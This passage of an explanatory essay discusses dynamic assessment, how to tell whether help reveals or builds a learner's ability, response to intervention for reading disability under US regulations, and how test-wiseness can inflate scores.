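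A defender of static tests could reply that the September test was too hard, and that an easier one, perhaps on recognising letters or rhymes, would separate some of the 70 children without any teaching. This is a fair criticism of studies that compare a dynamic test only with a static test that nearly everyone fails. But easier items often depend on what a child has learned at home. A child who has never seen a book in English may score badly on letters and still learn them within weeks.

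For that reason, researchers often recommend dynamic tests for bilingual children, but the evidence for this is limited. The 2024 meta-analysis by Wood and colleagues found similar correlations for bilingual and monolingual children, but it included few studies of bilinguals. Dixon and colleagues found that none of the 18 studies of reading growth explicitly examined whether dynamic tests predict well for children from diverse linguistic and cultural backgrounds. Their review of reading disorder found some evidence of a benefit for bilingual pupils.

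### If the schooling stays the same

Elliott and colleagues argue that all these forecasts share a problem, because the predictive validity of a dynamic assessment depends on the schooling that follows it. They imagine a girl, Olivia, who is struggling at school and scores low on standard tests. A dynamic assessment suggests that she has much untapped potential. But if her school keeps teaching her as before, she will probably keep struggling, and the forecast will be wrong. Vygotsky's finding that children made less progress when they were unlike their classmates is consistent with this argument.

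Incremental validity depends on children like Olivia, whose static and assisted scores disagree. When a dynamic test improves a forecast, these children tend to do better than others with the same static scores. The positive results in the reviews therefore suggest that children realize some of this potential with the schooling they actually get. A weak result is harder to interpret, because the test may have been inaccurate, or it may have been accurate and the schools may not have taught what the children could learn.

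This makes the claim of untapped potential hard to refute. If Olivia fails, a defender of the test can blame the teaching, and can do so again if she fails with a better teacher. To rule this out, researchers would have to specify beforehand what kind of teaching should bring out the potential and how long it should take.

They could then recruit pupils with equally low static scores, some needing few hints on the dynamic test and others many, and randomly assign pupils from each group to ordinary lessons or the specified teaching. Suppose both groups gain three points in ordinary lessons, but with the specified teaching, pupils who needed few hints gain 12 points and those who needed many gain five. The dynamic test would then have identified who would benefit more from that teaching, although it did not predict gains in ordinary lessons. If both groups instead gained eight points with the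 specified teaching, the hint counts would not have identified who would benefit more, and unchanged schooling could not explain that result.

One experiment of this kind would count only against the forecast for the type of teaching it used. Someone could still propose another type, but each proposal would need its own evidence. After several failures, it would be unreasonable to keep telling parents that a test had found potential in their child.

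### Should a test try to predict at all?

The American psychologist Carl Haywood thought prediction was the wrong aim for researchers. In a 1993 passage quoted by Elliott and colleagues, he wrote that correctly predicting a child's failure at school should bring little satisfaction, since researchers can predict it from plenty of other information. He wanted assessments that show teachers "how to defeat those very predictions".

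If an assessment leads to effective help for struggling pupils, a follow-up study may make it look inaccurate. Suppose a test identifies 20 pupils as likely to fail, the school gives them effective help, and 15 of them pass. A researcher who only compares the forecasts with the results will count 15 mistakes. To tell whether the forecasts were wrong, the researcher would need to know how similar pupils did without extra help.

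Haywood is right that predicting failure is of little use if nobody acts on the prediction, but a school that wants to prevent failure still has to predict it. If the school can afford extra lessons for only ten pupils, it needs to know which pupils would fail without them, and ideally which would learn most from them. Dynamic tests seem able to improve the first of these predictions for some beginners, particularly in reading.

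A test that predicts how well those ten pupils will learn may not show a teacher what to teach them. *When, How, and If Intelligence Testing Matters for Academic Achievement* finds some evidence that dynamic tests predict outcomes, but less evidence for their consequential validity, which concerns the effects of using the scores. It leaves open whether a pupil's difficulties in a dynamic assessment can help a teacher choose a more suitable teaching method.

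## How can we tell whether help revealed an ability or built it?

The child who got stuck on the pencil problem and then wrote "eight" gained one point, whether the examiner gave away the answer, explained the word "pack" or taught a method. To find out which of these happened, the examiner has to keep testing, usually with a transfer task, a new task that needs the same skill but differs from the helped one by a known amount.

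### What each explanation predicts

If the examiner supplied the answer, the child can write "eight" again but will fail when the teacher needs 50 pencils. Detterman (1993), a sceptic about transfer, recalls a training study in which a woman with an intellectual disability handed a shop clerk all the money in her pocket. The clerk counted out the right amount and showed her how to do it. She got her shopping by relying on the clerk's skill with money, and would presumably have failed at a ticket machine.

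If the examiner removed an obstacle, a brief remark should be enough, and it should help with everything the obstacle was blocking. A child who only misunderstood "pack" should now be able to work out how many packs of 12 or 25 a teacher needs, without further help. Kuhn and Dean (2005), in *Is Developing Scientific Thinking All About Learning to Control Variables?*, describe a possible real case, in which they suggested that sixth graders who were doing badly at school focus an investigation on the role of a single factor. This had a significant effect on whether the pupils controlled the other factors, which looks like a different skill. Perhaps they could already do that but had never had a question that called for it. Or they may have worked out the strategy for themselves once the question was clear, in which case the suggestion helped to build the skill.

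If the examiner taught a method, success should depend on how much the child was taught and what the teaching covered. A child who has learned to count up in sixes may be able to solve a problem about 50 pencils in packs of six, but not one about packs of 13.

| What happens next | Answer supplied | Ability revealed | Ability built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same problem again | Success | Success | Success |
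| New problem, same method | Failure | Success | Success |
| Parts of the skill the help did not cover | Failure | Success | Usually failure |
| More help of the same kind | No change | Little change | More success |
| Encouragement alone, instead of the help | Not enough | Sometimes enough | Not enough |

### Letter series at increasing distances

In *Children's Learning and Transfer of Inductive Reasoning Rules*, Ferrara, Brown and Campione (1986) studied transfer in third and fifth graders with average or high IQs, using letter series like the one Mira and Tom solved. Each child learned, with graduated prompts, to solve two kinds of series. One kind was like N G O H P I Q J. The other was like P Z U F Q Z V F, in which P and U move forward while Z and F stay the same.

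The researchers then set new problems and counted the hints each child needed. Near transfer problems used the same relations between letters in new combinations. Far transfer problems added something new, such as a run that goes backwards, as on Mira and Tom's third test. In the most distant problems, the child had to finish encoding a spy's message. Its letters moved alternately one place forward and one place back in the alphabet, so SHIP would become TGJO.

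Ferrara and colleagues set the distance by analysing what had changed between the problems. Perry similarly defines near transfer as transfer to similar tasks that need the same rules, and far transfer as transfer to dissimilar tasks that need similar rules. Definitions like these let a researcher set the distance before seeing any results. But the distance also depends on how the learner solved the original problem. A backwards run was a small change for Tom, but Mira would have needed a new method for it.

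Children with high IQs needed fewer hints to learn the original series, and their advantage grew as the new problems became less like the original ones. But IQ was an imperfect predictor of how individual children would do. Brown and Ferrara described some children who learned slowly but transferred widely, as Tom did, and others who learned quickly but transferred little.

*Linking Dynamic Assessment with School Achievement* (Campione and Brown, 1987) describes related work in which five-year-olds chose the missing piece of a patterned grid, first alone, then with hints, then with hints on transfer problems, and finally alone again. Adding hint counts to IQ improved predictions of how much a child would gain between the two unaided tests. The number of hints needed for transfer predicted the gain better than the number needed for the original learning. How far children could extend a rule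 was therefore more informative than how quickly they learned it, at least for later puzzles of the same kind.

These results fit the idea that the children learned rules rather than answers, but they help less in deciding whether the hints taught them those rules. Swanson and Howard mention Embretson's objection that a hint count may only be a better estimate of the ability a child started with. A child who needs one hint for a backwards run may have learned a lot from the forward series, or may always have been good at such puzzles. Backwards runs are probably also harder for someone who has never seen a letter series, so children may need some of the extra hints because the problems are harder, not because they differ more from the original ones. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give the distant problems to similar children who had no lessons on the original ones.

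### Why transfer cannot date an ability

If a child solves a new problem where the old answer would be wrong, the child isn't just repeating an answer they were given. But we still can't tell when the child acquired the ability, because good teaching also transfers to new problems. A teacher might spend ten minutes teaching a child to count up until there are enough, and the child might then solve problems about pencils, eggs and buses. Another child who had known the idea for years, and only needed to be told what a pack was, would solve just as many.

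An ability that a learner already had can also be narrow. A child whose family sells eggs in boxes of six might have learned to count in sixes at home and never tried it with another number. Explaining the word "pack" would reveal this ability, but the child would fail with packs of 13, and the examiner might wrongly conclude that the explanation had taught the child to count in sixes.

Failure on a transfer task is also ambiguous, because learners may have a method without noticing that it applies. Needham and Begg (1991), in *Problem-oriented training promotes spontaneous analogical transfer*, define spontaneous transfer as using information from one problem to solve another without an explicit hint. In five experiments, they gave people a training passage and later a new problem. People who tried to solve or explain the training problem before hearing the solution were more likely to transfer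 it than people who studied the same passage to remember it. Studying to remember did improve memory for the training, so a memory test would have favoured the group that transferred less.

After a learner fails, an examiner can ask a question such as "Does this remind you of anything we did earlier?" If the learner then succeeds, they already knew the method but had not recognised that it applied.

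### Further checks on one memory strategy

Belmont and Mitchell tested one strategy in several ways, which shows what other checks can add. Children heard a list of, for example, seven words and had to recall the last three, then the first four. They pressed a button to hear each word, so they could pause between words for as long as they liked. The best strategy is to rehearse the early words, adding one at a time, then hurry through the last few and say them immediately. A computer recorded the timing and identified the strategy when the pauses grew longer through the early words and then became short.

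The researchers compared 18 gifted children, who were about eight years old and had an average IQ of 138, with 18 adolescents, who were about 15 and had an average IQ of 76. They matched the groups on mental age, which averaged 11. The table shows how many in each group used the strategy, calculated from the published proportions.

| Stage | Lower-IQ group (of 18) | Gifted group (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
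| Alone, before any help | 4 | 6 |
| After a first hint | 4 | 10 |
| Alone, after full teaching and a different task | 14 | 16 |
| Alone, on a changed version of the task | 6 | 13 |

Every list had different words, so nobody could succeed by repeating a supplied answer. The strategy also seems to have helped recall. In the gifted group, those who used it without help recalled an average of 4.50 words, compared with 3.00 for the others. In the lower-IQ group, the averages were 3.68 and 2.29.

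The first hint offered encouragement but little content. The examiner said that the early words were the hard part and suggested thinking about them for longer, without saying how. Afterwards, four more of the gifted children used the strategy, but no more of the lower-IQ group did. Those four probably knew how to rehearse but had not thought of doing it here. However, the hint suggested spending longer on the early words, and the computer recognised the strategy by longer pauses on those same words. "Have another go and take your time" would have been a cleaner test.

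The examiner then taught the strategy over eight lists, gave the children five lists from a different task, and returned to the original task without helping. Most children in both groups still used the strategy. The teaching had either built an ability they could use alone or brought out one they already had.

Learners who improve by similar amounts with help can differ once it is removed. On Swanson and Howard's rhyming task, hints raised the average score of skilled readers by 1.24 sets of words and that of the 12 children who had only a reading disability by 1.25. The examiners later repeated, without hints, the hardest set each child had managed with them. The skilled readers kept about 70 per cent of their gain and the other group 40 per cent. However, the children were hearing the same words again, and the last hint had recited the whole set in order, so some may have remembered the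 answer. Removing the help is more informative when the examiner also changes the items.

**Delay.** In a second study, Belmont and Mitchell taught the strategy to another 18 children, aged 12 to 15 and with an average mental age of 11, using letters instead of words. A week later, the children still used it on the original task when tested by an examiner who did not know which of them had received extra teaching. A week is long enough for a remembered answer or a temporary boost in confidence to fade. But the delay does little to show whether the teaching revealed an ability or built it, since a well-taught ability should also last a week.

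**Varying the amount of help.** After the initial teaching, all 18 children tried a changed version of the task alone. The researchers then taught nine of them, chosen at random, how to adapt the strategy to the new version. The other nine continued with it without further teaching. A week later, the children who had been taught twice recalled more on all three tests. Their advantage was greatest when they had to point to where a letter had appeared in the list, a task neither group had practised. Only they rehearsed to any significant degree on that task.

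This is what we would expect if the lessons were building an ability. If the initial teaching had removed an obstacle to a strategy the children already knew, a second lesson should have made little difference. But the second lesson also covered something new. According to Belmont and Mitchell, it got the children to compare two versions of the strategy, so its content may have mattered more than the extra time. Researchers could test the effect of amount alone by giving different groups one, two or four lessons of the same kind. If performance rose steadily with the number of lessons, that would suggest the lessons were building the ability. A jump after one lesson and little change afterwards would suggest a removed obstacle, although a child can also learn a simple new idea in one lesson.

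Neither study had a control group that took all the tests without any teaching, so some of the ten extra children in each group who used the strategy after the teaching might have found it through practice. The second study avoids this problem for its second lesson, because the children who did not get that lesson kept practising.

Vogelaar and colleagues included an untaught group and also removed some likely obstacles for all the children. Before both analogy tests, every child named the shapes in the puzzles and copied them. Not knowing the word "pentagon" or being unable to draw one is therefore unlikely to explain why children who received hints improved more. Removing obstacles before the first test makes it less plausible that any later gain came from revealing an existing ability, at least for the obstacles the researchers thought of.

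A child may already use a strategy in another format before being taught it. Before teaching the memory strategy, an examiner could ask a child to learn a telephone number and listen for whether the child repeats the early digits while adding new ones. A child who does that already has much of the strategy, and the lesson may only have shown the child that it works for word lists. Belmont and Mitchell tested the children beforehand only on the recall task. Ferrara (1987), in *Learning Mathematics in the Zone of Proximal Development*, looked more broadly at what preschoolers already knew about counting, as part of her work on how children respond to beginning mathematics lessons.

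Signs of an ability that the examiner observes before helping are the most direct evidence that the ability already existed. A lack of such signs is weaker evidence that the ability was missing, because the examiner may just have chosen another format the child found difficult.

### Preparation for future learning

Bransford and Schwartz (1999), in *Rethinking Transfer*, argue that ordinary transfer tests miss much of what people gain from earlier learning. In these tests, people have to solve a new problem alone, without books, feedback or a chance to revise their answer. Bransford and Schwartz propose testing whether earlier learning helps people learn something new, which they call preparation for future learning.

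In one study, fifth graders and college students planned how to save bald eagles from extinction. Both groups produced poor plans, so an ordinary transfer test would suggest that the college students' extra years of education had done nothing for them. But when the researchers asked what each group would want to find out, the fifth graders asked mostly about the eagles, such as what they eat, while the college students asked more about the habitats that eagles depend on. The college students' questions would probably have led to better plans if they had been able to pursue them.

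Another of their examples is closer to a measurement. Some college students looked for patterns in data from psychology experiments, while others summarised a text about the same experiments. Both groups then heard a lecture. About a week later, the students who had worked with the data were much better at predicting the results of a new experiment. A third group spent longer on the data but heard no lecture, and predicted poorly. So without the lecture, the researchers would have missed most of the benefit of analysing the data.

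This is close to what Campione and Brown did when they kept offering hints on transfer problems. It also complicates the comparison between revealing and building, because a lesson may leave a child unable to solve anything new but better able to learn from the next lesson. Teaching can build this readiness too. To detect it, researchers need a comparison group that gets only the second lesson. Even then, they learn only that the first lesson changed something, not whether the child could do the original task all along.

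### When only the trained task improves

Cognitive training is practice meant to strengthen general mental processes. Many programmes aim at executive functions, which include resisting impulses, switching between ways of thinking, and working memory (holding information in mind while using it). Children who score well on tests of these functions also tend to do better in reading, mathematics and science. If weak working memory holds a pupil back in all three subjects, strengthening it should help in all three.

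Cognitive training has mostly had disappointing results. Elliott and colleagues find evidence that laboratory training can improve specific processes, at least in the short term, but that the gains tend not to carry over meaningfully to the classroom. They also report that researchers remain divided, with some still regarding cognitive training as a powerful way to improve executive functions. Both views could be right, since a programme might improve what it trains without improving schoolwork.

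If training had removed an obstacle to schoolwork, pupils should have improved at many untrained tasks. The narrow gains look more like a newly built skill. In Swanson and Howard's number task, for example, the examiner showed children several ways of remembering an address, including saying 2-4-6-3 as 24 and 63. A pupil who learns this trick will remember more digits but won't find it easier to follow a teacher's explanation of fractions. Coaching for an exam can produce the same kind of gain. Another possibility is that training does strengthen working memory, but something else was holding the pupils back. Elliott and colleagues note that the link between executive functions and school achievement may not be causal.

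Pupils get new lessons every day, so a real improvement in their ability to learn should eventually show in their schoolwork. A defender of training might borrow from Bransford and Schwartz and argue that its benefits will appear only when pupils have something new to learn. That would be a good reply if researchers had tested pupils only on unfamiliar puzzles.

### Abilities that are partly formed

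Vygotsky's maturing functions are, by definition, partly developed. If a child has part of an ability and help brings out the rest, neither "revealed" nor "built" fully describes the change. Sternberg (2015), in *Dynamic Instruction for and Assessment of Developing Expertise in Four Ethnic Groups*, uses the phrase "developing expertise", which suits such cases better than a word for something a child either has or lacks.

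Dividing the ability into parts removes some of the difficulty. To solve the pencil problem, a child has to know what a pack is, see that the problem is about equal groups, count up in sixes, and stop at the first total that is large enough. The child may have known how to count in sixes for a year but only just learned when to stop, in which case the help revealed the counting and built the knowledge of when to stop. The same applies to the memory strategy, since a child may know how to rehearse without knowing when it is worth doing.

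Other parts of the question are a matter of degree. A child who counts correctly to 48 in sixes on three attempts out of ten has some ability to do it, just as someone who remembers half a poem knows it to some extent. There is no sharp line between having the ability and lacking it, but the examiner can still say how much the child's performance changed and with what help.

Belmont and Mitchell's figures give a rough answer. In both the gifted and the lower-IQ group, ten more children used the strategy alone after the teaching than before it, so a gain score would be the same for both. But after the first hint, the number using the strategy rose by four in the gifted group, which was 40 per cent of the eventual rise, and did not rise in the lower-IQ group. The help therefore seems to have revealed more ability in the gifted children and built more in the others. What it built in the lower-IQ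 group was also less flexible, as only six of those children adapted the strategy when the task changed.

A more careful version would use separate groups. In an invented example, researchers randomly divide 200 children into four groups, each averaging three right answers out of ten on a first test. The first group retakes the test a week later with nothing in between and again averages three. The second group averages four after practice, the third averages five after the same practice with encouragement, and the fourth averages nine after practice, encouragement and a lesson. Of the six points the fourth group gained, we can attribute one to practice, one to encouragement and four to the lesson. The point from encouragement is the clearest case of revealed ability, because the encouragement contained no information about how to solve the problems. The lesson may still have both revealed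 ability and built it.

Sometimes an examiner has to give a yes or no anyway, and where to draw the line depends on what the answer will be used to decide. A teacher deciding whether to skip a lesson on division can reasonably count a child as able to divide if the only help the child needs is "take your time." Someone examining a trainee pharmacist should be stricter, because there may be nobody at the counter to give that reminder.

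## When can a learner's failure be blamed on poor teaching?

American schools also have to decide, yes or no, whether a child who cannot read has a disability. The child may have a lasting difficulty with learning to read, or may just have had bad lessons. If bad lessons are the cause, classing the child as disabled would be a mistake, and the school might never improve the lessons.

### The legal exclusion

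Under the US federal regulation *§ 300.306 Determination of eligibility* (eCFR), a group of professionals and the child's parent decide together whether the child has a disability. They may not class the child as disabled if the "determinant factor" is a lack of appropriate instruction in reading or mathematics, or limited English. This ban applies only if the child does not otherwise qualify, so a deaf child who has also had poor reading lessons is still eligible.

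Children with serious reading problems usually come under the category of specific learning disability. For this category, eCFR's *§ 300.309 Determining the existence of a specific learning disability* requires the group evaluating the child to consider data showing that qualified staff taught the child appropriately in ordinary classes, and results from repeated tests of the child's progress.

Failure is stronger evidence of disability after good teaching than after bad. Suppose 10 of 100 poor readers have a disability that would make them fail in any ordinary class. With weak lessons, half of the other 90 also fail, so only 10 of the 55 children who fail, or 18 per cent, have the disability. With good lessons, only nine of the other 90 fail, so 10 of the 19 children who fail, or 53 per cent, have the disability. A school that classed all 19 as disabled would still be wrong about nine of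 them.

### Why schools stopped relying on IQ

In 1982, a National Research Council panel reported on why American schools placed so many minority children and boys in classes for pupils with mild intellectual disabilities. The panel recommended that schools assess an individual child only after ruling out problems with the teaching.

To identify learning disabilities, schools used a different test. Educators had to document a large gap between a child's IQ and the child's achievement in a skill such as reading (Balu, Zhu and colleagues, 2015, *Evaluation of Response to Intervention Practices for Elementary School Reading*). The reasoning was that a child with a high IQ ought to read well, so poor reading pointed to a specific problem. But a bright child who is badly taught will show the same gap.

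The gap is also a poor guide to which children need what help. Elliott and Resing (2015), in *Can Intelligence Testing Inform Educational Intervention for Children with Reading Disability?*, report that researchers found no educationally meaningful differences between poor readers with high and low IQs. In two meta-analyses, IQ predicted very little about how children respond to reading intervention, and a short test of word reading predicted it much better. The gap is also less reliable than the two scores it is calculated from, because both contain measurement error. If both tests have a reliability of 0.90 and correlate at 0.60, the formula for gain scores gives the gap a reliability of only 0.75.

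In 2004, Congress barred states from requiring districts to use the gap between IQ and achievement to identify learning disabilities, and allowed districts to base the decision partly on how a child responds to research-based teaching. Elliott and Resing note that many clinicians still use the gap. They suggest this is partly because poor readers often fear being thought unintelligent and welcome a diagnosis that separates reading from intelligence.

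### From the classroom to individual help

Response to intervention is a system in which schools give pupils increasingly intensive teaching and treat continued failure under good teaching as evidence of disability. It usually has three tiers. Schools begin by screening every pupil with a brief test of skills such as naming letter sounds or reading words, and repeat this at least twice a year.

Tier 1 is the classroom teaching that all pupils get. In the early grades, it should cover the sounds in words, the links between letters and sounds, fluency, vocabulary and comprehension. Pupils who score somewhat below the standard also get Tier 2, typically in a small group led by an adult. The school tests them often to see whether the help is working. Tier 3 is for pupils who are far behind or have not responded to Tier 2. It offers more time, smaller groups or individual teaching.

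Rosa, an invented first grader, reads eight words correctly in a minute on the September screening test. The school's cut-off is 15 and her classmates average 20. The school tests her every week as she moves through the tiers:

| Teaching | Length | Rosa's score at the end | Rosa's weekly gain | Classmates' weekly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classroom lessons only | 6 weeks | 11 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Small group added | 14 weeks | 18 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
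| Individual tutoring added | 10 weeks | 33 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The last column is there because teachers can learn more about a pupil's progress by comparing it with that of peers who receive the same instruction, as *Response-To-Intervention in Finland and the United States* describes. If the whole class had gained only half a word a week, the school should have suspected the lessons before Rosa. The same applies to the small group. If the other three children in it gained 1.2 words a week, the group teaching worked for other poor readers, and the school can learn more about Rosa from her failure there. The comparison isn't perfect, since some of those children may have had help at home.

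If the school had stopped after the small group, it might have concluded that Rosa could not learn at a normal rate. She did with her own tutor, although she still finished 32 words behind her classmates' average of 65. The safest report ties her rate of learning to the teaching she received, stating that she gained half a word a week in a small group and one and a half with individual tutoring. This does not prove that the tutoring caused the change, because she might have sped up in the spring without it.

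### Tutoring as a diagnostic test

The psychologist Marie Clay argued in 1987 that nearly all research on the causes of reading disability was seriously flawed because it had not accounted for the quality of the children's teaching. Bad teaching can leave children with gaps in knowledge and poor learning strategies that look like a disability.

In *Cognitive Profiles of Difficult-to-Remediate and Readily Remediated Poor Readers*, Vellutino, Scanlon and colleagues (1996) taught poor readers first and looked for causes afterwards. They tested children from kindergarten onwards and gave poor readers daily tutoring in first grade. After one semester, most of the tutored children read within or above the average range. Some of that improvement may be regression to the mean, since the researchers had picked the children for their poor reading. The results still suggest that many children who look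 disabled in first grade mainly need better teaching.

The researchers then compared children who had improved readily with those who had not. Tests of skill with the sounds of language separated the two groups and tests of visual skills did not, as should happen if problems with sounds cause reading disability. The children who were hard to help had also done worse on sound-based tests in kindergarten, before the tutoring began, so the failed tutoring cannot have caused that difference. Differences in what the children heard and practised before school might have caused it, and Clay's objection applies to those early experiences as well as to lessons.

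Vellutino and colleagues thought that the abilities behind reading vary continuously, so poor readers can't all be sorted into those with a disability and those with a bad teacher. A child who is strong in these abilities may learn from mediocre lessons, while a child who is weak in them may struggle even with excellent ones. For a child in between, the outcome depends on both ability and teaching, so it makes little sense to ask which one caused the failure.

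A later experiment shows that the number of "treatment-resistant" children depends on the treatment. Scanlon, Vellutino and colleagues (2005), in *Severe Reading Difficulties*, found that extra help in kindergarten left fewer children resistant at the end of first grade, whichever kind of help they got that year. First-grade teaching that emphasised the sounds in words also left fewer resistant children than teaching that emphasised reading connected text. Some children who would have counted as resistant in one programme could therefore have learned in another.

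### The 2015 federal evaluation

Balu and colleagues found 27 studies published since 1999 on interventions for struggling readers, and concluded that well-designed, closely monitored small-group teaching could improve specific reading skills. Researchers had closely supervised much of this earlier teaching, and Balu and colleagues wanted to know what happened when schools ran the system on their own.

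They studied 146 elementary schools in 13 states during the 2011–12 school year, all with at least three years' experience with response to intervention. They could not assign pupils to extra help at random, so they used the schools' cut-offs, a method called regression discontinuity. At a school with Rosa's cut-off of 15, a child who scores 14 and a child who scores 15 read almost equally well in September, but usually only the child who scores 14 gets the extra help. If the two differ in the spring by more than their September scores predict, the help is the likely reason.

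The results for pupils near the cut-off were disappointing. In first grade, assignment to extra help lowered scores on a broad reading test by 0.17 standard deviations, which the researchers estimated was about a tenth of a year's learning. The estimated effect on first graders' speed at reading single words was −0.11, and the effects in second and third grade were +0.10 and −0.01. These last three effects were not statistically significant.

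Averages hid large differences between schools. On the broad first-grade test, the estimated effect was negative in 81 schools (significantly in 15) and positive in 38 (significantly in four). If the help had made no difference anywhere, we would expect roughly three significant results in each direction by chance. Chance could therefore explain the four significant positive results, but it is unlikely to explain the 15 negative ones.

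In about two-thirds of the schools, at least some of the extra help took place during the main reading lesson, so it may have replaced teaching the pupils would otherwise have had. In first grade, 45 per cent of schools also gave extra help to some groups who already read at or above grade level. Those groups got about 160 minutes of it a week, while weaker groups in the same schools got about 155. Balu and colleagues suggest that schools may also have picked the wrong children, or taught them things they did not need.

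The special-education researcher Douglas Fuchs called the methods of the national evaluation of Response to Intervention "fundamentally flawed" and said that many of the schools had not run the system competently (Vanderbilt University, *A simpler structure, better implementation may be part of the solution*, 2017). *Critique of the National Evaluation of Response to Intervention* (2017) argues that simpler versions of the system would be easier for schools to run well. A commentary published alongside it, *Too Much, Too Soon?* (2017), turns to controlled trials of reading interventions to answer questions that the evaluation could not.

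The method shows what happened to pupils just below the cut-off, but almost nothing about a child like Rosa, who scored far below it. Balu and colleagues warn against concluding that intensive help fails the weakest readers. *Linking Assessment to Intervention* (2026), a chapter in a Guilford Press book, draws roughly that conclusion anyway. It cites the evaluation as evidence that more intensive instruction "does not work", and recommends detailed cognitive testing for children who do not respond. The evaluation compared extra help with ordinary lessons only for pupils near the cut-off, and did not compare more intensive teaching with cognitive testing.

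If experienced schools often deliver the teaching badly, as Fuchs complains, the system itself may not be to blame, but a pupil's failure to respond in one of those schools is weak evidence of disability.

### How much teaching is enough?

Even a school that teaches well has to decide who counts as a non-responder. Suppose Rosa's classmate Omar starts the same ten weeks of individual tutoring with a score of 35 and finishes with 41, a gain of 0.6 words a week. Omar is the non-responder if the school requires a gain of at least one word a week, but Rosa is if it requires a final score of 40. If the school counts only pupils who miss both targets, it will identify neither child, and if it counts pupils who miss either, it will identify both. Dixon and colleagues report that critics object to such arbitrary cut-offs, and to making children "wait to fail" before they get a diagnosis.

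If a school counts the slowest tenth of pupils as non-responders, one pupil in ten will be a non-responder however good the teaching is. With a fixed target, the number can fall when lessons improve.

These problems may help explain why response to intervention has spread further as a way to organise help than to diagnose. Samuels (2017), in *RTI May Fall Short in Flagging Certain Students*, reported that schools had widely adopted it for struggling pupils, but that researchers were finding its benefits for identifying learning disabilities far less clear.

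The law also does not specify how good the teaching must be or how long it must last. The federal regulation refers to "an appropriate period of time" but gives no number of weeks. DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, requires a difficulty to persist for at least six months despite appropriate intervention. Rosa's 24 weeks of extra help would fall just short. Six months is a reasonable convention, but slow progress in reading does not become a disability at the end of the sixth month.

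*Response to Proven Intervention (RTPI)* (2021) proposes that schools use programmes whose evidence of effectiveness is rated "strong" or "moderate" under federal education law. This would leave schools with fewer excuses for weak lessons. The need is large, since 32 per cent of American fourth graders scored below the "basic" level in reading in 2017. But a programme that works on average may not suit a particular child, and a school can deliver a proven programme badly.

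As in Olivia's case, a pupil's defender can always blame the teaching and ask for another tutor, a different method or another six months. Some of these requests are justified, as Rosa's tutoring shows. But Elliott and Resing note that a small proportion of children make too little progress even with the most powerful teaching available, and a school that keeps granting such requests may deny them support they need. People who test language models also struggle to decide when they have tried enough prompts and training to conclude that a model cannot do a task.

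A school needs to decide beforehand what it will try and for how long, and then record what it actually taught the child. Someone else can check the claim "no response to 14 weeks of small-group teaching, four times a week", but not a claim as vague as "does not respond to teaching".

### A quicker forecast

Rosa learned slowly for 20 weeks before she got a tutor. A dynamic assessment might have shown in October that a small group would not be enough for her. In *Dynamic Assessment and Response to Intervention*, Grigorenko (2008) compared the history, assumptions and evidence of the two approaches and concluded that they belong to one family, because both combine assessment and teaching in one activity. She advised supporters of response to intervention to learn from the frustrations as well as the achievements of dynamic assessment, which is much older.

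Gain scores are unreliable, and this affects a pupil's weekly gain too. Frequent testing reduces the problem, because one bad day affects a line fitted through 14 weekly scores less than it affects a comparison of two scores. An examiner who sees a child once cannot collect weekly scores, but can finish months earlier.

*Examining the Predictive Validity of a Dynamic Assessment of Decoding* describes a direct test of such a forecast. The researchers followed 134 first graders who had made too little progress during six weeks of ordinary lessons. The children then had 14 weeks of small-group tutoring and took a weekly test of how fluently they read words. The dynamic assessment explained 3 to 13 per cent of the variance in their final scores or growth that other predictors did not explain. The share depended on the outcome and on which predictors the researchers controlled for. These included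 ordinary decoding tests, progress during the first six weeks, and a set of measures such as vocabulary and IQ.

The assessment explained 13 per cent more of the variance, which the researchers call relatively small. The gain may be larger in a whole class, because these children had all done badly in ordinary lessons, and a predictor usually explains less when pupils are more alike. But even with the added information, many predictions about individual children could still be wrong.

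Simpler tests that involve no teaching also help. In *Predicting response to early reading intervention for children at risk for dyslexia*, Gellert, Petersen and Elbro (2026) followed 101 Danish first graders through a programme of 76 sessions and found that phonological awareness and letter knowledge were among the strongest predictors of how well the children read afterwards.

A forecast is safest when it is used to give a child more teaching. If Rosa had gone straight from ordinary lessons to individual tutoring and gained 1.5 words a week, she would have reached 32 by the time she actually reached 18. If the forecast was wrong and a small group would have been enough, the school would have wasted some of a tutor's time. Using the same forecast to class her as disabled would be much riskier, because she would not yet have had the teaching that was predicted to fail.

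Dynamic assessment can also point to a problem with the teaching. If a child who has learned almost nothing in class since September learns to read several new words in half an hour with an examiner, the school should find out what has been happening in the class. The child may only need individual attention, or the lessons may have left out something the examiner taught.

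## When do scores rise without a rise in ability?

Lessons can also raise a pupil's score without improving the ability the test is meant to measure. A pupil may learn to watch the time, or to recognise the kind of answer that is usually right. Some of these lessons make the score more accurate and others less, and the size of the rise doesn't show which.

### Hard or easy for the wrong reason

Samuel Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), describes two kinds of construct-irrelevant variance, in which something other than what the test is meant to measure affects scores. Construct-irrelevant difficulty makes the test harder for some people, as when a science test written in complicated sentences gives weak readers low marks for science they know. Construct-irrelevant easiness makes it easier for some people, as when a musician in a sight-reading exam already knows the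 piece and plays it well without reading much of it.

The same practice can make one learner's score more accurate and another's less accurate. Suppose Nadia and Paul both score 24 out of 40 on a multiple-choice history test. A tutor then spends an hour with them on old papers, and advises them to skip questions that take too long and to choose the longest answer when they are unsure. Nadia knows her history, but used to run out of time with eight questions left. Paul always finished but has large gaps in his knowledge, and now he guesses better. On the next test both score 30, although neither has learned any history. The new score is closer to what Nadia knows, but it is too high for Paul, whose first score was about right.

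Whether a rise in scores counts as inflation also depends on what the test is meant to measure. Messick gives the example of skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which is arguably irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but is part of the broader ability that American mathematics teachers call "mathematical power". A course in writing clear explanations would therefore inflate scores on a test of mathematical knowledge, but higher scores on a test of mathematical power would reflect a real gain in ability.

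### Answering from the wording alone

Paul's trick is an example of test-wiseness. Millman, Bishop and Ebel defined this in 1965, in a passage quoted in *The Relationships between Test-Wiseness*, as a person's "capacity to utilize the characteristics and formats of the test", or of the test-taking situation, to get a high score. They considered it logically independent of knowledge of the subject. A test-wise reader can answer the following question even though the company never existed:

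In the 1840s, the Corvane Canal Company lost most of its income because of an

- A. drought
- B. strike by its boatmen
- C. increase in canal tolls that led many merchants to send their goods by road
- D. new railway

Only option C is grammatical after "an". It is also the longest, as right answers often are, because question writers add details to make them clearly correct. It also repeats the word "canal" from the question.

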